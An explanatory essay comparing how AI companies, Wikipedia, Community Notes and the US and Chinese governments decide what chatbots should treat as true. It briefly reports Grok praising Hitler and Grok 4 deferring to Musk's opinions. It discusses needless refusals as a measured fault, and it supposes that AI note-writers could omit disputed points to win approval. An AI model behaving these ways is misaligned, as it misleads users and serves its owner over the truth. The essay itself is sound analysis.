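Suppose two doctors separately examine the same scans for tumours. Half of the scans show a tumour, and each doctor is right 80% of the time. If doctor A sees a tumour on a scan, the chance that doctor B will report one is

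$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

Suppose A and B check the same scan for a tumour. If A sees one, the chance that B will report one is 0.68. If A sees none, the chance is 0.32. The hospital turns A's report into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier score against B's report. When A sees a tumour, A's expected penalty is about 0.22 for reporting it and about 0.35 for lying. If A reports a tumour without looking at the scan, the expected penalty is about 0.28. A does best by looking carefully and reporting honestly, as long as B does the same, and the hospital never has to find out who has a tumour.

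The two doctors could do better by agreeing to always report a tumour. The forecast for B would be 0.68 and B would always report one, so A's penalty would fall to about 0.10. A later version of the method removes this incentive. It takes how often the doctors' reports match on the same scan and subtracts how often A's report on one scan matches B's report on a different scan. Honest doctors match 68% of the time on the same scan and 50% on different scans, so they score 18 points. Doctors who always report a tumour match 100% of the time on both, so they score zero.

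Neither version helps when honest experts share a misconception. Suppose a fault in the scanner leaves a shadow that most doctors mistake for a tumour. They will agree with each other and score well, while the one doctor who recognises the shadow will lose points. If that doctor knows what the others think, he or she can score better by reporting a tumour that isn't there. A hospital can fix this by including scans of patients whose biopsy results it already has and giving those scans extra weight. The doctor who recognises the shadow will then score higher than the others. This only works for conditions that a biopsy can confirm or rule out.

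## How companies, encyclopaedias and governments decide what counts as true

No test, such as a biopsy, can settle most of the questions people ask a chatbot, so someone has to decide how it should answer. Companies, encyclopaedias and governments have written rules for this, and each rule relies on somebody's judgement. We can ask whether each rule could ever correct an error that most people believe, and whether people in power could manipulate it for their own ends.

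### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made the first full proposal in *Truthful AI* (2021). They wanted AI systems to be truthful, which means avoiding false statements. They thought honesty, which means asserting only what you believe, was a worse target because it isn't clear what it means for an AI to believe something. A rule that required only honesty would also reward a company for building a model that believed whatever sold the company's products.

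No system can avoid every falsehood, so they proposed a rule against negligent ones. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Deciding whether a statement qualifies takes two steps:

1. Evaluators work out how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence, including any that came out later.
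2. They ask whether an AI system could have known this at the time, for example by comparing the statement with what similar systems would have said.

Suppose an AI that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have been more accurate or would have said they didn't know. The evaluators ignore how capable this particular system was, so a company can't excuse its falsehoods by using a weak model.

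Under this comparison, a model isn't negligent for repeating a misconception that nearly every other model has also learned from the web. *Truthful AI* discusses a similar problem, in which all sellers have the same incentive to make their AIs exaggerate, and suggests that the evaluators could build their own model for comparison. But that model would probably have learned from much the same web pages.

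On questions they can't settle, the evaluators would penalise overconfident statements, such as an unqualified claim that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but allow cautious ones. A model could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Under this rule, a model in 1984 could have suggested, but not stated as fact, that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers.

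Evans and colleagues imagined institutions called certifiers, which would test a system before its release, and adjudicators, which would rule on complaints about particular statements afterwards. Cheap automated checks could handle most complaints, leaving enough money for panels of specialists, or juries with time to study the subject, to investigate a few thoroughly.

The evaluators need at least as much knowledge as the systems they judge. If they can't verify a claim, they must either penalise it, which loses the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept it, which permits deception. In 2021 a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost every question. That is no longer true in parts of mathematics, where evaluators would now need a proof checker.

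### The fear of official truth

Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the evaluators in their proposal and use them for censorship and propaganda. They mentioned the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might first appoint sympathetic judges. Later judges might treat the early rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the early judges had approved, so the bias could outlast the people who introduced it.

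Some critics thought this warning was too mild. One objection was that evaluators can only enforce what their society accepts as true, so a sixteenth-century version of the scheme would have certified an AI that recommended leeches for a fever. This objection is strong against evaluators who forbid dissent, but weaker against a scheme that lets a model question leeches as long as it mentions that most doctors recommend them.

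*Truthful AI* recommends basing rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent, and using either several evaluators or a decentralised system modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a political group to capture a majority, but easier to capture at least one. If a group has a 10% chance of capturing any given evaluator, it has a 41% chance of capturing at least one of five, but less than a 1% chance of capturing a majority. These figures assume that the captures are independent, but a government that appointed the heads of all five could capture them together.

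Critics also doubted the decentralised models. Prediction markets work on questions that events soon settle. Wikipedia and academia deal with questions that are more political and take longer to settle, and both attract persistent complaints of bias. If people could choose their own evaluator, each ideology might have one that certified its own chatbots. Users could then usefully learn from a certificate whose views a chatbot shared, but not whether it was right.

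### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The *Model Spec* (2025) is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On factual questions, a model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so a model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. A model also shouldn't avoid a subject just because it is controversial. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can change some of these defaults, for example by having a model argue against affirmative action.

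Where people disagree, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The most widely accepted view usually has the most evidence too. But in the late 1980s most specialists still accepted the acid theory of ulcers while trial results were starting to support a bacterial cause, and the rule includes no method for weighing acceptance against evidence.

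OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality" on a very broad scale. It has still had to decide which moral questions have only one acceptable answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used public input when it revised the document in September 2025, and a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises.

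OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of these rules. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
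- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but most people aren't asking about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

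Saying something false is not one of the five faults, so a model could get the facts wrong and still score well by describing two sides of a dispute politely and evenly. The test also left out web search, so it did not cover how a model chooses which websites to trust, although the rule on factual questions depends on reliable sources.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test, which covers the whole Model Spec with 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a seven-point scale, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The grader's own score was the highest, which may be a coincidence, since people had checked the grading notes against responses they had labelled themselves. The scores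 show how closely models follow OpenAI's rules, but a model could follow them perfectly and still repeat a mistake from a source that OpenAI considers reliable.

Anthropic aims for what it calls political even-handedness, which according to Fortune (2025) means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic tests this by giving a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a higher minimum wage. A grader model assesses whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. In the November 2025 results, Meta's Llama 4 scored 66% for even-handedness, while the other models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored between 89% and 97%.

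Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders applied different standards of even-handedness. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

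Equal treatment is a good rule for disputes about values, but it would be a bad one for a pair of requests about whether vaccines cause autism. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, address this by limiting Claude's reticence mainly to questions where informed people disagree about values or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, and seeking the truth may mean disagreeing with experts. This is more permissive than following the consensus, but Anthropic still has to judge which evidence is clear. (The authors include several Claude models, so the models have also had some say in their own rules.)

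Neither company's political test would easily detect favouritism towards the company itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests a simple check in *Design Sketches* (2025). Testers could describe the same scandal to the model twice, setting it once at the model's developer and once at a competitor, and compare the answers.

### Grok and the rewritten encyclopaedia

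Elon Musk's company xAI has published many of the instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 the company instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and later blamed outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

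Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but should agree with the company. Nobody seems to have told it to defer to its owner. xAI then instructed it to base its answers on independent analysis, not on what Musk or xAI had said.

Musk had announced a more ambitious plan that June. He wanted to use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain it on the result. He argued that models learn too much garbage from uncorrected text.

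The plan could reduce the number of errors. Suppose 10% of the statements in a corpus are false, and a model corrects 80% of those but also spoils 2% of the true ones. The share of false statements falls to $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 3.8\%$. But the remaining errors are the ones the model treats as true, and no source in the rewritten corpus contradicts them, so a later model would be less likely to detect them. Keeping the original text would make it possible to reverse the changes.

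Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to a public test of the idea. It launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Readers could report mistakes but couldn't edit the articles.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared almost all of these articles with Wikipedia. Much of the text was closely derived from Wikipedia, even in many articles that didn't acknowledge it. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed the most. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which spreads conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. In a separate comparison, Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's but had fewer references per word.

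Using Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources to judge its rival assumes that Wikipedia's editors are right, which is what Musk disputes. Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with quality ratings from outside researchers, and almost everyone would distrust Stormfront without consulting a list. But both studies measured sources and text, not accuracy. An article can cite an unreliable website for a true statement or a reliable newspaper for a false one.

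### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's rule is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. Editors don't have to establish that the statement is true, and for years the policy described the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Editors can't add their own discoveries, however well supported, and they should cover competing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources.

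This moves the problem to the choice of sources. Editors look for publishers with a reputation for checking facts. They discuss the frequently disputed ones and record their conclusions in a public list. In 2017, for example, they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was generally unreliable. Their method is a form of reflective equilibrium, since they judge newspapers partly by whether their stories prove accurate, and judge stories partly by which newspapers published them.

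Wikipedia's method works fairly well on established subjects. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts review 42 pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopaedia each article came from. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which disputed the study's methods.

Wikipedia's editors are open about its main limitation. One of their essays says that in Galileo's time, Wikipedia would have reported as fact that the Sun goes round the Earth. If Galileo had tried to correct the article, other editors would have removed his changes as original research. He would have had to publish elsewhere first and then wait for other scholars to take him seriously.

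### How Community Notes finds agreement

X uses a different method, called Community Notes, to correct misleading posts. Users can write a note giving context, and other users rate whether it is helpful. The note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta began testing its own version in the United States in 2025.

The algorithm has to separate notes that people find helpful from notes that merely suit their politics. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

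$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. $\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes in general. $f_u$ is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, and $f_n$ is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. What remains, $i_n$, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.4.

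The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, but the resulting scale has tended to match left and right in the United States. It also penalises large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_n$, so when either helpfulness or politics could explain a note's ratings, it tends to attribute them to politics.

A simplified example leaves out these penalties. Suppose 90 raters are on the left, with $f_u = -1$, and 10 are on the right, with $f_u = 1$. All 100 raters are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.3.

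| Note | Helpful to the left | Helpful to the right | Helpful overall | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a right-wing politician | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 | −0.5 | No |
| Links to the full video of a speech | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Repeats a myth both sides believe | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

The first note would beat the second in a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes its popularity to the number of left-wing raters. This deals with errors that people on one side share for political reasons. It doesn't help with the third note, because both sides make the same mistake.

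The notes that are shown seem accurate, at least on some subjects. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, reviewers judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They used the scientific consensus as their standard, on a subject with good published evidence, so notes about politics could be less accurate.

Coverage is much worse. Also in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had written accurate notes. On 74% of these posts, X never showed the note to all users. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, but the result is what we should expect from the algorithm. If one side believes a false claim, its members are unlikely to rate the correction as helpful, so the posts where the two sides disagree most about the facts are the hardest to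 correct.

X began letting AI bots write notes in 2025. Forethought points out that these notes need the same approval from human raters as any others but can appear much sooner. It estimates that an AI-written note costs roughly 1 to 10 cents per post. It also imagines a similar system for the whole web, in which models would predict which notes readers will find helpful so that the notes could appear before anyone has rated them.

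People may prefer AI-written notes to human ones. In a 2024 experiment on "Supernotes", a model combined several existing notes on the same post into one, and participants preferred the result to the best existing note about 75% of the time. However, a model that writes for approval from both sides may learn to leave out whatever either side dislikes, because raters judge helpfulness, and a note that avoids the disputed point can seem helpful to everyone.

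### Government requirements

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

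One of the order's examples of a bad answer is a model's statement that it would be wrong to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The *Model Spec* has almost the same example and gives "Yes" as the correct answer to whether misgendering one person would be acceptable, so the government and the company agree on this question.

Other parts of the order are harder to call neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it links to it. Whether people have unconscious biases, and how much these affect what they do, are partly questions for psychologists. A model that followed the evidence on these questions could meet the order's first requirement and still be suspected of breaking the second.

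The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and ask for documents such as the model's acceptable use policy and a summary of how it works. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't include an answer key or a standard test, so each agency has to decide whether a model is truthful enough. If a company doesn't comply, an agency can cancel its contract and charge the company for removing the model.

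The order doesn't apply to chatbots sold to the public, but companies often sell versions of the same models to the government. Fortune reported that Anthropic's announcement about even-handedness came while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing is weak evidence of pressure, because Anthropic had been publishing assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

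China directly regulates what chatbots tell the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to make generated content more accurate and reliable and to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit false and harmful information, as well as content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. They don't specify what a provider should do if an accurate answer damages the national image.

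A 2024 technical document turns these rules into tests, and it became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a model from passing by refusing everything, including harmless questions about Chinese history.

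The document also requires providers to sample each source of training text before using it, and to leave out any source where more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful under the rules. This filtering works like the publication bias in the example of the 40 laboratories. The *Model Spec* includes a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as an example of one a model should answer fully, and its sample answer mentions that Chinese newspapers and textbooks leave the killings out. A model trained only on those newspapers and textbooks would have no way to learn about them.

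### Correction and capture

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Could it correct an error most people hold? | Who could capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Truthful AI* | Evaluators, with other AI systems for comparison | Yes, if the evaluators follow the evidence | Whoever appoints the evaluators |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Company staff, with models as graders | Yes, when good sources already reject it | The company, or a customer it can't afford to lose |
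| Grokipedia | Grok | Yes, if Grok reasons better than its sources | The owner of xAI |
| Wikipedia | Published sources, as ranked by editors | Only after reliable sources have done so | Organised editors, or whoever controls the press |
| Community Notes | Raters who usually disagree | Only if both sides accept the correction | X, by changing the algorithm |
| The US order | The agency buying the model | Possibly, but it gives no method | The administration |
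| China's rules | Regulators, and providers applying their tests | Yes, on subjects the state doesn't mind about | The state already controls them |

Most people can be wrong about something that specialists get right, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Wikipedia and the two companies' rules handle this case well because they rely on published evidence rather than popular opinion. When specialists are wrong too, as they were about ulcers, a rule that follows reliable sources repeats the error until those sources change. A model that may disagree with experts could correct the error sooner, but it could also contradict experts who are right.

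The rules that allow the quickest corrections are often the easiest to capture. xAI could correct a widespread error in Grokipedia overnight, because nobody outside the company has to agree, and it could introduce one just as quickly. Community Notes is difficult to capture by recruiting supporters, because recruits who rate like one side are counted as part of that side, but this also means it can only make corrections that both sides already accept. China's rules are rigid and still controlled by one party, which shows that slow correction isn't enough to prevent capture.

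Relying on many volunteers isn't always enough either. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and used it to promote nationalist versions of history, including sympathetic accounts of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War. They could block editors who objected. The foundation that runs Wikipedia published a report on this in 2021, after other editors had removed the group's leader. Readers of Croatian could compare the articles with those in other languages, which the group didn't control.

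Outsiders can check Community Notes in a similar way, because X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings. In February 2025 Musk complained that governments and the traditional media were gaming the system, and said he would fix it. If X changed the algorithm to favour its owner's opinions, anyone with the earlier code could run both versions on the same ratings and see which notes had disappeared. Nobody outside xAI can do this with Grok, because its answers depend on training that outsiders can't repeat as well as on its published instructions.
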